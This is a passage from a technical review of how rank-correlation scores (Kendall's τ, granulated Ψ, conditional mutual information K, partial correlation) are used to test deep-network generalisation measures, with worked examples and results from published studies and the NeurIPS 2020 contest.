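### Kendall's τ

The usual score is Kendall's τ, which the statistician Maurice Kendall proposed in 1938. It compares the networks two at a time:

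τ = (C − D) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of networks, so n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. C is the number of pairs that the measure and the gap rank in the same order, and D is the number that they rank in opposite orders. The score is 1 if the two orders match for every pair, −1 if they are opposite for every pair, and close to 0 if the measure is unrelated to the gap.

Take six made-up networks with three depths and two strengths of dropout:

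| Network | Depth | Dropout | Gap (points) | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 17 | 33 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 13 | 23 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.5 | 9 | 13 |

There are 15 pairs. The measure is higher for network 2 than for network 1, although network 1 has the larger gap, and the same happens with networks 3 and 4 and with networks 5 and 6. The other 12 pairs agree, so τ = (12 − 3) ÷ 15 = 0.6.

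Some studies also report Spearman's ρ, which is the Pearson correlation between the networks' positions in the two rankings. For these six networks ρ is 0.83, so a ρ from one study and a τ from another can't be compared directly.

### Ties

Some measures give many networks the same value. The parameter count, for instance, doesn't change with the learning rate. In the formula that Jiang and colleagues use, called τ-a, a tied pair adds nothing to C or D but still counts in the denominator, so a measure with ties cannot reach 1. Their grid of 2,187 setups has nine combinations of depth and width, and about 11% of all pairs share the same combination. The parameter count could therefore score at most 0.89, even if it ordered every other pair correctly.

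Other versions penalise ties less. Suppose a measure is 1 for network 1 in the table above and 0 for the other five. It orders five pairs correctly and ties the other ten, so τ-a is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. Leaving out the tied pairs gives a perfect score of 5 ÷ 5, even though the measure doesn't distinguish between the other five networks. A compromise called τ-b divides the same 5 by the square root of (pairs untied on the measure) × (pairs untied on the gap), which gives 5 ÷ √(5 × 15), or 0.58.

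This problem occurred in *Granuscore* (2026), a study of how to score the level of detail in a text. A language model used as a rater often gave several answers the same level, and it got the highest Kendall score of all the methods. The paper warns that the ties inflated this score by removing the harder comparisons.

The choice matters even more within small groups of networks. If three networks differ only in learning rate, they all have the same parameter count, so τ-a is 0 but τ-b is zero divided by zero. SciPy, a widely used Python library, computes τ-b by default and returns "not a number" here. If the code then skips such groups, the score for parameter count comes only from groups where depth or width varies, and parameter count looks much more strongly related to the gap than it is. Nakai and colleagues specify τ-a, which avoids this problem.

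### Comparing networks that differ in one hyperparameter

The τ of 0.6 in the example hides a serious failure, which is that the measure is wrong about the effect of dropout at every depth. Dropout lowers the gap but raises the measure, so someone who trusted the measure would switch dropout off. The measure does correctly fall as the networks get deeper and their gaps shrink. The errors on dropout hardly affect τ because depth changes both the gap and the measure much more than dropout does.

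Jiang and colleagues introduced the granulated Kendall coefficient, Ψ, to expose such failures. It compares only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter:

ψᵢ = the average of τ over all groups of networks that differ only in hyperparameter i

Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψₖ) ÷ k

where k is the number of hyperparameters. In the example, two groups differ only in depth. One contains networks 1, 3 and 5, the other networks 2, 4 and 6, and τ is 1 in both, so the score for depth is 1. Three groups of two networks differ only in dropout, and τ is −1 in each, so the score for dropout is −1. The average is Ψ = 0.

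The groups are small in real studies too. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) explains the calculation with two values each of learning rate, batch size and optimiser. The learning rate then has four groups of two networks, one for each combination of the other two settings, and τ in each group can only be 1 or −1 unless there is a tie. In the 2019 grid, each of the seven hyperparameters has 729 groups of three networks, and τ in each group can only be 1, ⅓, −⅓ or −1, so the average is precise only because there are so many groups.

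The 2,187 setups form about 2.4 million pairs, but Ψ uses only the 15,309 (0.6%) that differ in exactly one hyperparameter. The other pairs affect only τ. For example, parameter count and the VC-dimension measure have identical scores on every hyperparameter and the same Ψ of −0.154, but their τ values are −0.175 and −0.251 because they put some networks that differ in both depth and width in a different order.

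Jiang and colleagues illustrate the purpose of Ψ with the depth-only measure described earlier. Ψ separates it from the path norm (0.11 against 0.311), while τ barely does (0.362 against 0.373). The depth-only measure nearly matches the path norm on τ because two thirds of all pairs differ in depth. In Ψ, depth is only one of seven hyperparameters, and the measure's random guesses on the other six score about zero.

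### Reference points for reading a score

A Ψ of 0.3 is hard to judge without knowing what a useful measure could score on the same networks. Jiang and colleagues provide two reference points.

The noisy oracle adds random noise to each network's true gap. It can't be used as a measure in practice because the true gap requires test data, but it shows how well a measure would score if it gave the gap with a known error. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 (2 percentage points), the oracle has a τ of 0.714 and a Ψ of 0.487. At 5 percentage points, τ falls to 0.438 and Ψ to 0.256.

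Ψ is lower because networks that differ in one hyperparameter often have similar gaps. In the six-network example, 2 points of noise would almost never reverse gaps of 20 and 9, but would reverse gaps of 10 and 9 about 36% of the time. The oracle's scores also show which hyperparameters are difficult. With 2 points of noise, it scores 0.717 on depth but only 0.360 on width, so a score of 0.27 on width is better than it looks.

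The other reference point, the canonical ordering, consists of the rules of thumb from the previous section. Each rule gets a score only for its own hyperparameter. The table compares three measures with the rules and the oracle.

| | Rule of thumb | Oracle, 2 points of noise | Magnitude-scaled sharpness | Path norm | Spectral bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.969 | 0.657 | 0.148 | 0.270 | −0.762 |
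| Depth | 0.909 | 0.717 | 0.824 | 0.934 | −0.908 |
| Weight decay | 0.735 | 0.388 | 0.741 | 0.338 | −0.073 |
| Learning rate | 0.733 | 0.536 | 0.762 | 0.049 | −0.665 |
| Batch size | 0.652 | 0.380 | 0.570 | 0.252 | −0.262 |
| Width | 0.171 | 0.360 | 0.269 | 0.178 | −0.240 |
| Optimiser | −0.055 | 0.374 | 0.297 | 0.153 | −0.131 |
| Ψ | – | 0.487 | 0.516 | 0.311 | −0.434 |
| τ | – | 0.714 | 0.484 | 0.373 | −0.537 |

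Magnitude-scaled sharpness surpasses the oracle on Ψ, as Jiang and colleagues stress, but its τ is far lower than the oracle's and only slightly better than that of an oracle with 5 points of noise. A measure can also beat the oracle on one hyperparameter without using any information about the trained network. The rule for weight decay does this, scoring 0.735 against the oracle's 0.388. The oracle's random noise often reverses a small difference between two networks, while a rule orders them correctly whenever the hyperparameter has its usual effect, however small.

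The rules suggest a stricter test than the ones in the study. Each setup gets 0, 1 or 2 points per hyperparameter, from the value that should generalise best to the value that should generalise worst, and its score is the sum. When only one hyperparameter varies, this score orders the networks by the rule for that hyperparameter, so its Ψ is the average of the first column, 0.588. That is higher than the Ψ of any measure Jiang and colleagues tested, and one can compute the score before training any network. The score doesn't explain why networks generalise, since the rules come from years of looking at test errors, but it shows that a measure can reach a high Ψ just by reflecting the hyperparameters. Anyone who proposes a measure for choosing hyperparameters should report this baseline.

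### Which measures ranked the networks well

The next table gives the main results on CIFAR-10, with the hyperparameters on which each measure pointed in the wrong direction.

| Measure | τ | Ψ | Wrong direction on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude-scaled sharpness, worst case | 0.484 | 0.516 | None |
| Sharpness bound, worst case | 0.400 | 0.398 | Dropout |
| PAC-Bayes bound, random noise | 0.293 | 0.360 | Dropout, width |
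| Magnitude-scaled sharpness, random noise | 0.365 | 0.315 | Dropout |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | None |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | None |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.078 | 0.154 | Depth |
| Final training loss | 0.149 | 0.147 | Dropout |
| Inverse margin | 0.124 | 0.121 | Dropout, weight decay |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | Dropout, width |
| Parameter count | −0.175 | −0.154 | Depth, width |
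| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | All but depth |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | All seven |

Sharpness measures scored best as a family. Scaling the change in each weight to that weight's size made the most difference for dropout, raising the worst-case score from −0.359 to 0.148. The worst-case bound ranked the networks better than the PAC-Bayes bound even though it is always looser, so a tighter bound does not necessarily rank networks better.

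Gradient noise at the end of training also correlated in the correct direction with generalisation on every hyperparameter, but its Ψ of 0.292 in the main results is probably too high. When Jiang and colleagues trained the grid five times, its Ψ averaged 0.221, with a standard deviation of 0.017 between runs. Magnitude-scaled sharpness varied much less, with an average of 0.512 and a standard deviation of 0.006.

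The norm-based measures did worst. The spectral bound multiplies the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input, and it was higher for networks that generalised better, whichever hyperparameter varied. Distance from the starting weights also correlated negatively with the generalisation gap, although some theories hold that networks that stay close to those weights generalise better. Jiang and colleagues suspected weight decay, because it pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their starting values, but the correlation was still negative among networks trained without it. Dropout seems to be part of the cause, because it narrowed the gap while making the norms larger.

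Reversing the spectral bound's ranking would give a τ of 0.537, the highest in the table. But the reversed measure would be a different hypothesis, that networks with larger layer norms tend to generalise better, which contradicts the theorem behind the original measure. This new hypothesis would need a test on new networks.

Products of norms score badly largely because of depth, since multiplying the norms of more layers usually gives a larger number. Jiang and colleagues also tried versions that combine the same layer norms as a sum, which rank networks of equal depth in the same order. For the spectral norms, this changed the score for depth from −0.909 to 0.909 and left the other six scores unchanged. τ rose from −0.559 to 0.102, and Ψ rose from −0.482 to −0.223. For the Frobenius norm (the square root of a layer's summed squared weights), τ rose from −0.297 to 0.418 and Ψ from 0.117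 to 0.378, which was enough to outscore the path norm. A low score may therefore reflect how a bound handles depth more than the quantity it is built on.

The results on house numbers (SVHN) are good evidence for preferring Ψ to τ. From CIFAR-10 to SVHN, the τ of magnitude-scaled sharpness rose from 0.484 to 0.568, while its Ψ stayed almost the same, at 0.517 on SVHN. The path norm's τ rose from 0.373 to 0.563, while its Ψ fell slightly to 0.294. The τ values rose because depth had a more consistent effect on the SVHN networks, not because the measures had improved. The artificial measure based on depth alone had a τ of 0.624 on SVHN, higher than both.

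Some of these figures differ within the preprint. The appendix gives the path norm a Ψ of 0.280 and a score of −0.190 on dropout, while the main table gives 0.311 and 0.270. The appendix row closely matches the five-run averages for the path norm divided by the margin, so someone probably swapped the labels. The Fisher–Rao norm also differs slightly, with a τ of 0.090 instead of 0.078. The oracle differs too, as expected if each table uses fresh noise. Anyone quoting a score should check it against the version that Jiang and colleagues published at ICLR 2020.

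### What the average can hide

Ψ must be close to 1 to show that a measure can reliably rank networks for each hyperparameter, although Jiang and colleagues argue that a high Ψ is enough. With seven hyperparameters, a measure that is perfect on six and exactly backwards on the seventh has a Ψ of 5 ÷ 7, or 0.714, which is well above that of any measure in their study. The inverse margin shows the same cancellation in real data. It scores 0.758 on depth and −0.593 on dropout, and its Ψ of 0.121 is far from both. A study should therefore always publish the separate scores, which take up one row of a table.

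The choice of hyperparameters also changes the result, even when the networks and measures stay the same. Without dropout in the grid, the Ψ of the inverse margin would have doubled to 0.240. The Ψ of the unscaled sharpness bound would have risen from 0.398 to 0.524, and magnitude-scaled sharpness would have led it by 0.053 instead of 0.118.

Equal weighting counts width and the optimiser as much as depth, although the rules of thumb for the first two have almost no predictive value. Weighting each hyperparameter by how much it changes the gap would let a few large effects dominate the result, which is the problem with τ. Equal weights are probably the better default, as long as the grid leaves out hyperparameters with no measurable effect.

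Each hyperparameter's score is also an average over its own groups, 729 in the 2019 grid. A measure might predict the effect of batch size correctly for every shallow network and wrongly for every deep one, and still get a middling score. Dziugaite and colleagues objected that the 2019 methods can obscure a measure's failures and successes, and proposed scoring by the worst case instead.

### How later studies use the scores

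Ψ became a common way to present a new measure. *Intraclass clustering* (2021), which tests whether networks that separate sub-groups within a class generalise better, uses Ψ because it is simple and avoids overrating measures that work only when certain hyperparameters vary. The paper also compares its measures with the strongest family from 2019, including versions of magnitude-scaled sharpness that perturb only the layers' kernels. These versions often did better than the originals. Comparing a new measure with an improved version of its strongest rival is good practice because a weak baseline makes any new measure look better.

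*Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tests whether networks that can lose many weights without harm generalise better. It varied width, dropout, weight decay, depth and data augmentation, so its Ψ values can't be compared with those of Jiang and colleagues. It reports a standard error of only 0.00011 for Ψ, whereas retraining the grid in the 2019 study shifted the Ψ of most measures by about 0.003 to 0.007. The two collections of networks differ, but the reported error probably leaves out much of the variation between training runs, and a lead of 0.005 is weak evidence that one measure is better than another.

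Other studies vary far fewer hyperparameters. *Generalization Bounds with Data-dependent Fractal Dimensions* (2023) varied the learning rate and batch size, and reported the granulated coefficients along with Spearman's ρ. Its measure estimates how intricate the path of the weights is during training. With only two hyperparameters, Ψ can control for only two common causes, and a rule of thumb for each hyperparameter might already score quite well.

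Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, extended this line of work to vision transformers and graph neural networks. They treat the weights at each step of the last part of training as points and compute two measures from the distances between them. The first connects the points with the shortest possible tree and adds up the lengths of its links, each raised to a chosen power. The second, positive magnitude, is roughly the effective number of distinct points. Both appear in bounds that they prove, so a larger value should mean a larger gap. They found clear gains in the average granulated coefficients over earlier fractal measures across a range of models and datasets. This evidence is more varied than that of the 2019 study because it goes beyond small convolutional networks, but the average doesn't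 show whether the gains came from every hyperparameter or mostly from one.

Nakai and colleagues use Ψ only as a first screening of measures. They avoid a single correlation over all their networks because large differences in architecture could dominate it. They compute Ψ for the ordinary generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 and again for errors on corrupted images, to see whether a measure that ranks networks well on clean images also does so on corrupted ones.

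*Flatness After All?* (2025) still uses plain τ. It reports 0.84 for its best measure, which roughly counts the directions in which the loss curves noticeably around the trained weights. Approximations of the same quantity that take less compute scored 0.78 and 0.68. The paper also computes τ in a moving window covering half of the networks at a time, which helps show whether the agreement holds throughout the collection. The window does not hold any hyperparameter fixed, however, so it can't rule out a common cause.

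When only one hyperparameter varies, neither score can separate the measure from that hyperparameter. *Aggregation Dispersion* compared its networks at eight depths, and its best diagnostic had an average absolute τ of 0.67 with test accuracy. The paper notes that wherever the diagnostic falls steadily with depth, depth alone has the same absolute τ.

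## Testing agreement with hyperparameters held fixed

Ψ compares networks that differ in a single hyperparameter, but that hyperparameter can still change the measure and the gap separately. Jiang and colleagues (2019) therefore added a conditional mutual information score, K, which tests whether a measure still provides information about the gap once we know some of the hyperparameters.

### Two causal pictures

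The score is meant to distinguish two situations:

hyperparameter → measure → gap

measure ← hyperparameter → gap

In the upper picture, changing a hyperparameter reduces the measure, which in turn narrows the gap. In the lower picture, the hyperparameter changes both, but the measure has no effect on the gap. Keskar and colleagues found that large batches are associated with sharper networks and lower test accuracy. Other changes that reduce sharpness, such as a different learning rate, should also narrow the gap if the upper picture is right, but may not if the lower one is.

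Suppose someone trains 100 networks with a batch size of 32 and 100 with a batch size of 512, while also varying depth and learning rate. Across all 200, the sharper networks have larger generalisation gaps. One can test whether batch size alone explains this by comparing networks within each batch size. If it does, knowing which of two networks with the same batch size is sharper does not help predict which has the larger gap. Sharpness and the gap are then conditionally independent given the batch size. If sharpness itself matters, the differences in sharpness that come from depth and learning rate should still go with differences in the gap.

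The idea comes from the Inductive Causation algorithm, which Verma and Pearl published in 1991 for working out a causal graph from data. The algorithm starts with a line between every two variables, then removes the line between any two that are independent when some set of the other variables is held fixed. Jiang and colleagues shorten the procedure by assuming that hyperparameters affect the generalisation gap only through some property of the trained network that an ideal measure would capture. They then only need to test whether the line between the measure and the gap should be kept.

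rjohnson0186 (2020), in *Confusion About Contest Metric*, a thread on the forum of a contest that used the score, objected that a number computed after training cannot cause anything. The hyperparameters influence both the gap and the measure, so in this view the lower picture is always correct. Yiding Jiang, the contest's lead organiser, replied that a measure is a candidate for an unknown quantity that all the hyperparameters affect and that determines the gap. This seems a fair answer, since large weights or a sharp minimum exist before anyone computes a number from them. But the test can't show which way the influence runs. The noisy oracle, for instance, is an effect of the gap and not a cause, and it has the highest K in the 2019 study.

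### Building the score

The score uses only the order of two networks, as τ does. The calculation has five steps:

1. Take every pair of networks, a and b, in both orders. Record whether a has the higher measure and whether a has the larger gap.
2. Put the shares of the four possible outcomes in a two-by-two table.
3. Compute the mutual information of the table, which is how much one answer tells about the other. It is 0 bits if the answers are unrelated and 1 bit if each determines the other and both are split evenly.
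4. Choose a set of hyperparameters to hold fixed, split the networks into groups that share the same values for them, and average the mutual information over the groups. Divide by the conditional entropy, which is the average uncertainty about which gap is larger when only the fixed hyperparameters are known.
5. Repeat for every set of at most two hyperparameters, including the empty set. K is the lowest result.

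Seven hyperparameters give 29 such sets: the empty set, seven single hyperparameters and 21 pairs. In the grid of 2,187 setups, fixing two hyperparameters gives nine groups of 243 networks. The division in step 4 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. A reply to gjin (2020), who had asked about this step on the contest's forum, suggests checking that the true gap scores 1 when entered as the measure.

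The six made-up networks from the previous section show how this works. The measure orders 12 of the 15 pairs correctly, or 80%, and counting each pair in both orders gives this table:

| | Measure higher for a | Measure lower for a |
|---|---|---|
| Gap larger for a | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Gap smaller for a | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the two answers were unrelated, every cell would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The mutual information compares each cell with that value:

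2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.25) = 0.278

Each network in a pair is equally likely to be called *a*, so the entropy is 1 bit and the score with nothing fixed is also 0.278. The next table adds the results with one hyperparameter fixed, and compares the measure with one that depends only on depth and is higher for shallower networks.

| Held fixed | Groups | Example measure | Depth-only measure |
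|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One group of six | 0.278 | 0.610 |
| Dropout | Two groups of three | 1 | 1 |
| Depth | Three groups of two | 1 | 0 |
| K (the lowest) | | 0.278 | 0 |

With nothing fixed, the depth-only measure looks much better than the other. Once depth is fixed, the depth-only measure has the same value for both networks in each group, so it gives no information about the gap and its K is 0, as the score was designed to give. We can't fix both depth and dropout here, because each group would contain only one network, leaving no pairs to compare.

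The example measure's score of 1 with depth fixed deserves less credit, because the measure ranks the two networks in each group the wrong way round. Mutual information doesn't distinguish perfect agreement from perfect disagreement. Any measure without ties would score 1 here, even a random one, because each group has only one pair, which is ranked either correctly or in reverse.

When there are no ties, the score within a group depends only on the size of τ. If p is the share of pairs in the same order, which is (1 + τ) ÷ 2, the mutual information is

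1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The path norm had a τ of 0.373 in the 2019 study. The formula turns this into a mutual information of 0.103, which matches the value in the appendix for the path norm with no hyperparameters fixed. That result, the first of the 29, therefore adds nothing to τ and drops the sign of τ. Most published values look tiny because halving τ cuts the mutual information to about a quarter.

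### What the score found, and what it missed

The table shows K for some of the measures that Jiang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, both with no hyperparameters fixed and with depth fixed.

| Measure | Ψ | Nothing fixed | Depth fixed | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, 2 points of noise | 0.487 | 0.413 | 0.361 | 0.1637 |
| Spectral bound using distance from the starting weights | −0.508 | 0.254 | 0.118 | 0.0559 |
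| Magnitude-scaled sharpness, worst case | 0.516 | 0.174 | 0.142 | 0.0544 |
| Oracle, 5 points of noise | 0.256 | 0.152 | 0.124 | 0.0503 |
| Spectral bound | −0.434 | 0.219 | 0.081 | 0.0359 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.093 | 0.0329 |
| Path norm | 0.311 | 0.103 | 0.032 | 0.0240 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.341 | 0.050 | 0.156 | 0.0128 |
| Parameter count | −0.154 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.0000 |
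| Random numbers | – | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

The middle columns are probably the most useful to compare. The path norm loses more than two thirds of its information about the gap when depth is fixed, so most of its success came from depth. Magnitude-scaled sharpness loses less than a fifth. Distance from the starting weights becomes three times as informative, because it ranks networks correctly when depth changes and wrongly when most other hyperparameters change, and these effects cancelled when the two kinds of change were mixed. Parameter count gets exactly 0, as it should, because only depth and width affect it.

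Apart from the oracle, the measure with the highest K is a spectral bound that ranks networks backwards. Its Ψ is −0.508, but its K is 0.0559, just above the 0.0544 of the best sharpness measure. Jiang and colleagues say in their main text that this sharpness measure has the highest score overall, which is true of the measures in their main tables but not of the full list in the appendix. The lead of 0.0015 is too small to mean much, and neither the K nor the Ψ of the spectral bound should be read as support for the theory behind it. K is the same whether a relationship is positive or negative, as Jiang and colleagues point out when discussing the other spectral bound.

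With depth fixed, a measure that ranks all shallow networks correctly and all deep networks backwards can get the full score of 1. One can fix this by reporting Ψ next to K or, more strictly, by recording the sign of τ in every group and giving a group 0 when the sign is wrong.

Anyone reproducing the published values also has to decide what "fixed" means. In the contest's plan, also by Jiang and colleagues, all networks in a group have the same learning rate and depth, for instance, and the calculation above follows this version. The appendix of the 2019 study specifies a value for each of the two networks, and these may differ, so one table could hold the pairs in which a has no dropout and b has a dropout of 0.5. The published entropies fit this second version, since they are 0.831 with depth fixed and 0.840 with dropout fixed, while pairs of networks with equal values, counted in both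 orders, would give 1. In the six-network example, the second version lowers the score with dropout fixed from 1 to 0.65 and leaves K at 0.278. In other collections, K itself could change, so a study should state which version it uses.

### The objections of Dziugaite and colleagues

Dziugaite and colleagues discuss K in an appendix and raise three objections.

Fixing two hyperparameters may leave other common causes of the measure and the gap in place. If three or more hyperparameters change both, the measure and the gap remain related whichever two are fixed, even if the measure has no effect on the gap. For example, the baseline from the previous section that adds up points for all seven hyperparameters would still order many pairs of networks correctly after any two were fixed, because the other five would still vary. A K above zero therefore shows only that a measure does more than reflect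 one or two hyperparameters.

Fixing more hyperparameters is the obvious remedy, but it leaves fewer networks to compare. If all the hyperparameters are fixed and there is one network per setup, no pairs remain, so every measure would score zero and the test would wrongly show no link between any measure and the gap. Fixing six of the seven leaves groups of three networks, which are too small for mutual information. A measure that ranked each group at random would score about 0.39 on average, because three networks fall in a perfect or perfectly reversed order a third of the time. Ψ uses the same groups but avoids this bias because positive and negative values of τ cancel out. However, the remaining hyperparameter can still change the measure and the gap separately.

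Training several seeds per setup partly solves the problem. Each group then contains networks with identical hyperparameters, and the measure has to predict which seeds turned out better. Jiang and colleagues note in their contest plan that a good measure should be able to do this. The test is hard, though, because networks that differ only in seed often have very similar generalisation gaps, and noise in the test error can make a measure fail.

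The last objection is that K averages over the values of the hyperparameters in each set, so it is not a full worst-case test, even though it takes the lowest value over sets. A measure that works for small batches and fails for large ones can still get a reasonable score with batch size fixed. This objection is the easiest to answer, since the program already computes a value for every group and can report the lowest. Dziugaite and colleagues prefer to drop mutual information and score each comparison of two setups separately. They also say they are looking for measures that predict well under many changes, not trying to identify causal relationships.

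### The 2020 contest

The NeurIPS 2020 contest on predicting generalisation ranked entrants by K alone. The organisers computed K separately for each task and combined the results across tasks. They also supplied Ψ as a quicker approximation for entrants to use while developing a measure, and said that the two scores usually agreed closely.

There were eight tasks, numbered 1 to 9 with no Task 3:

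| Task | Phase | Networks | Images | Settings varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public | VGG-like (plain stacks of convolutional layers) | CIFAR-10 | Width, depth, dense layers, dropout, weight decay, batch size |
| 2 | Public | Network-in-Network | SVHN | Depth, dropout, weight decay, batch size |
| 4 | Development | Convolutional, with batch normalisation | 40% of CINIC-10 | Parameter count, depth, whether layers widen or narrow, weight decay, learning rate, batch size |
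| 5 | Development | As in Task 4, without batch normalisation | 40% of CINIC-10 | As in Task 4 |
| 6 | Final | Network-in-Network | Oxford Flowers (102 classes) | Width, depth, dropout, weight decay, learning rate, batch size |
| 7 | Final | Network-in-Network with dense layers | Oxford Pets (37 classes) | Depth, dense layers, dropout, weight decay, batch size |
| 8 | Final | VGG-like | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Width, depth, dropout, learning rate, batch size |
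| 9 | Final | Network-in-Network | CIFAR-10 | Width, depth, dropout, weight decay, batch size |

The final tasks used image sets that were not in the 2019 study, and in three of the four the networks trained with data augmentation, which that study had left out. Every network trained until it reached nearly 100% training accuracy or a fixed loss. The organisers report that two networks with the same architecture and regularisation could differ by up to 20 percentage points in test accuracy, depending on the optimiser, learning rate and batch size.

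The rules were meant to stop entrants from fitting their measures to the scoring data. A submission had to process a network in about five minutes on average. Each team could make at most five submissions a day during development and had one scored submission in the final phase. The code ran without internet access, and the organisers removed dropout layers and hid the choice of optimiser. Entrants could still see a network's depth and width, so it was sensible to hold these hyperparameters fixed in the score. The organisers provided two baselines, the VC dimension and a noisy version of the true gap, and expected few entries to beat the second.

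*Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization* (Jiang, Natekar and colleagues, 2021) describes the solutions of the top three teams, whose members co-wrote it. *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020), the report of the team Interpex, presents measures based on the network's internal representations of the images. The team Always Generalize measured how well a network performs on altered copies of images. The team BrAIn built graphs that link images with similar internal representations, and measured how much the labels vary between linked images. All three approaches depend on how a network processes data, while the norm-based measures of 2019 use only the weights. The three approaches did well on private tasks with one final submission each, which is better evidence than a high score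 on networks that a measure's inventors trained themselves.

The contest's score also had the weaknesses of K. The organisers asked for a number that rises with the gap, but a number that fell with it would score just as well, as Jiang confirmed in the forum thread. An entry could rank the flower networks correctly and the clothing networks backwards and get full marks for both. The groups were also small enough for chance to raise the score. The grids in the plan have between 32 and 96 setups per task, and with 32 setups, fixing two hyperparameters with two values each leaves groups of eight networks. A measure that ranked these at random would score about 0.06 on average, more than the K of the best sharpness measure in the 2019 study. With the empty set, all 32 networks form one group, which protects against purely random measures. But a measure that reflects depth and is otherwise random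 would score above zero when it should score zero. Shuffling the measure within each group many times and recomputing the score each time would show how much of it is due to chance.

### Partial correlation

Partial correlation is a simpler way to hold a hyperparameter fixed. One predicts the gap from the hyperparameter and keeps the prediction errors, called residuals. One then does the same for the measure and correlates the two sets of residuals. If the hyperparameter explains the whole relationship between the measure and the gap, this correlation is close to zero.

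In the six-network example, the ordinary Pearson correlation between the measure and the gap is 0.90. Depth can be held fixed by subtracting from each gap the average gap at that depth, and likewise for the measure. For the two networks of depth 2, the gaps of 20 and 17 become 1.5 and −1.5, and the measures of 30 and 33 become −1.5 and 1.5. Over all six networks, the correlation of these residuals, called the partial correlation, is −0.93. With dropout fixed instead, it is 0.99. Unlike K, the partial correlation shows immediately that the measure and the gap move in opposite directions when dropout changes at fixed depth. The sign reverses here on a perfectly balanced grid, although Jiang had argued on the forum that balance would rule out such a reversal (known as Simpson's paradox).

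Partial correlation usually removes a hyperparameter's effect by fitting a straight line, whereas subtracting averages works for any relationship between the hyperparameter and the gap. If the gap first falls and then rises as the learning rate increases, the line leaves part of the learning rate's effect in the residuals. The partial correlation can then be high just because the measure also varies with the learning rate.

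### The case of fractal dimension

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, used both partial correlation and a conditional independence test on a measure that had looked very promising, the fractal dimension of the path that the weights follow in training. Tan and colleagues trained each network to convergence, continued for 5,000 more steps, and treated the weights at each step as a point. They then connected samples of n points by the shortest possible tree and checked how fast its total length grows with n. If the length grows like n to the power m, the dimension is

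1 ÷ (1 − m)

Points along a smooth curve give a tree whose length stops growing, so m is 0 and the dimension is 1. Points spread over a surface give m = 0.5 and a dimension of 2. According to the theory, a higher dimension should go with a larger gap. The study tested a Euclidean version of the measure, which uses the ordinary distance between weights, and a loss-based version, which uses the average difference in loss on the training examples.

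The experiments repeated those of the 2023 study of data-dependent fractal dimensions, with six learning rates and six batch sizes. Fully connected networks with five or seven layers were trained on Californian house prices or MNIST, and AlexNet, an older image network, was trained on CIFAR-10. The next table gives Ψ for both versions, for the size of the final weights, and for the learning rate divided by the batch size. This ratio is known before training and is not a generalisation measure.

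| Networks | Euclidean dimension | Loss-based dimension | Size of weights | Learning rate ÷ batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.73 | 0.79 | −0.79 | −0.83 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.88 | 0.90 | −0.83 | −0.91 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.07 | −0.94 | −0.94 |

A Ψ of 0.88 or 0.90 is far higher than anything in the 2019 study, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the ratio of two hyperparameters orders the networks even better once its sign is reversed. The size of the weights has the largest absolute Ψ of the three measures in nearly every row, but the sign is positive for house prices and negative for images. A score that ignored the sign would make it look like the best of the three. The loss-based dimension also failed on AlexNet, because several networks with high learning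 rates had very high dimensions and small gaps. Tan and colleagues could not find out why the 2023 study had no such networks.

They then computed partial correlations separately for each batch size, holding the learning rate fixed. Each batch size had 60 fully connected networks of a given type, from six learning rates with ten seeds per learning rate. With both hyperparameters fixed, the measure mostly has to predict differences between seeds, and K cannot measure how well it does this when there is only one network per setup.

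For the Euclidean dimension, the partial rank correlation was not significantly different from zero in about two thirds of the 24 combinations of network, dataset and batch size. For the seven-layer networks on MNIST, it fell from 0.81 at batch size 32 to 0.19 at 256. The learning rate could therefore account for much of the apparent success, especially with larger batches. But 60 networks are too few to detect a correlation of 0.2 reliably, so a non-significant result is only weak evidence that there is no relationship.

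Tan and colleagues found fewer non-significant results for the loss-based dimension, 7 of 24, and suggest that it may be the better measure. This seems too generous, because the partial correlation was significant but negative in 7 of the 12 combinations on house prices, for example −0.65 for five layers at a batch size of 200 and −0.82 for seven layers. In those combinations, networks with a higher dimension had smaller gaps when the learning rate was fixed, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Counting significant results ignores the sign of the correlation, which is also the main flaw of K.

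The study's conditional independence test measures the mutual information between the values of the dimension and the gap, whereas K uses only the order of pairs. To see how large the mutual information could be by chance, Tan and colleagues shuffled the values among networks with the same hyperparameters and recomputed it. The dependence between dimension and gap was not significant in 20 of 24 tests on MNIST, but it was significant in most tests on house prices.

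Partial correlation and the independence test sometimes disagree about the same networks. For the loss-based dimension of seven-layer networks on MNIST at a batch size of 121, the partial correlation is 0.69 and highly significant, but the independence test gives a p-value of 0.30. The regression behind the partial correlation may have left some of the learning rate's effect in the residuals, or the independence test may have too little power with only ten seeds per setup. Replacing the fitted line with averages would help decide between these explanations.

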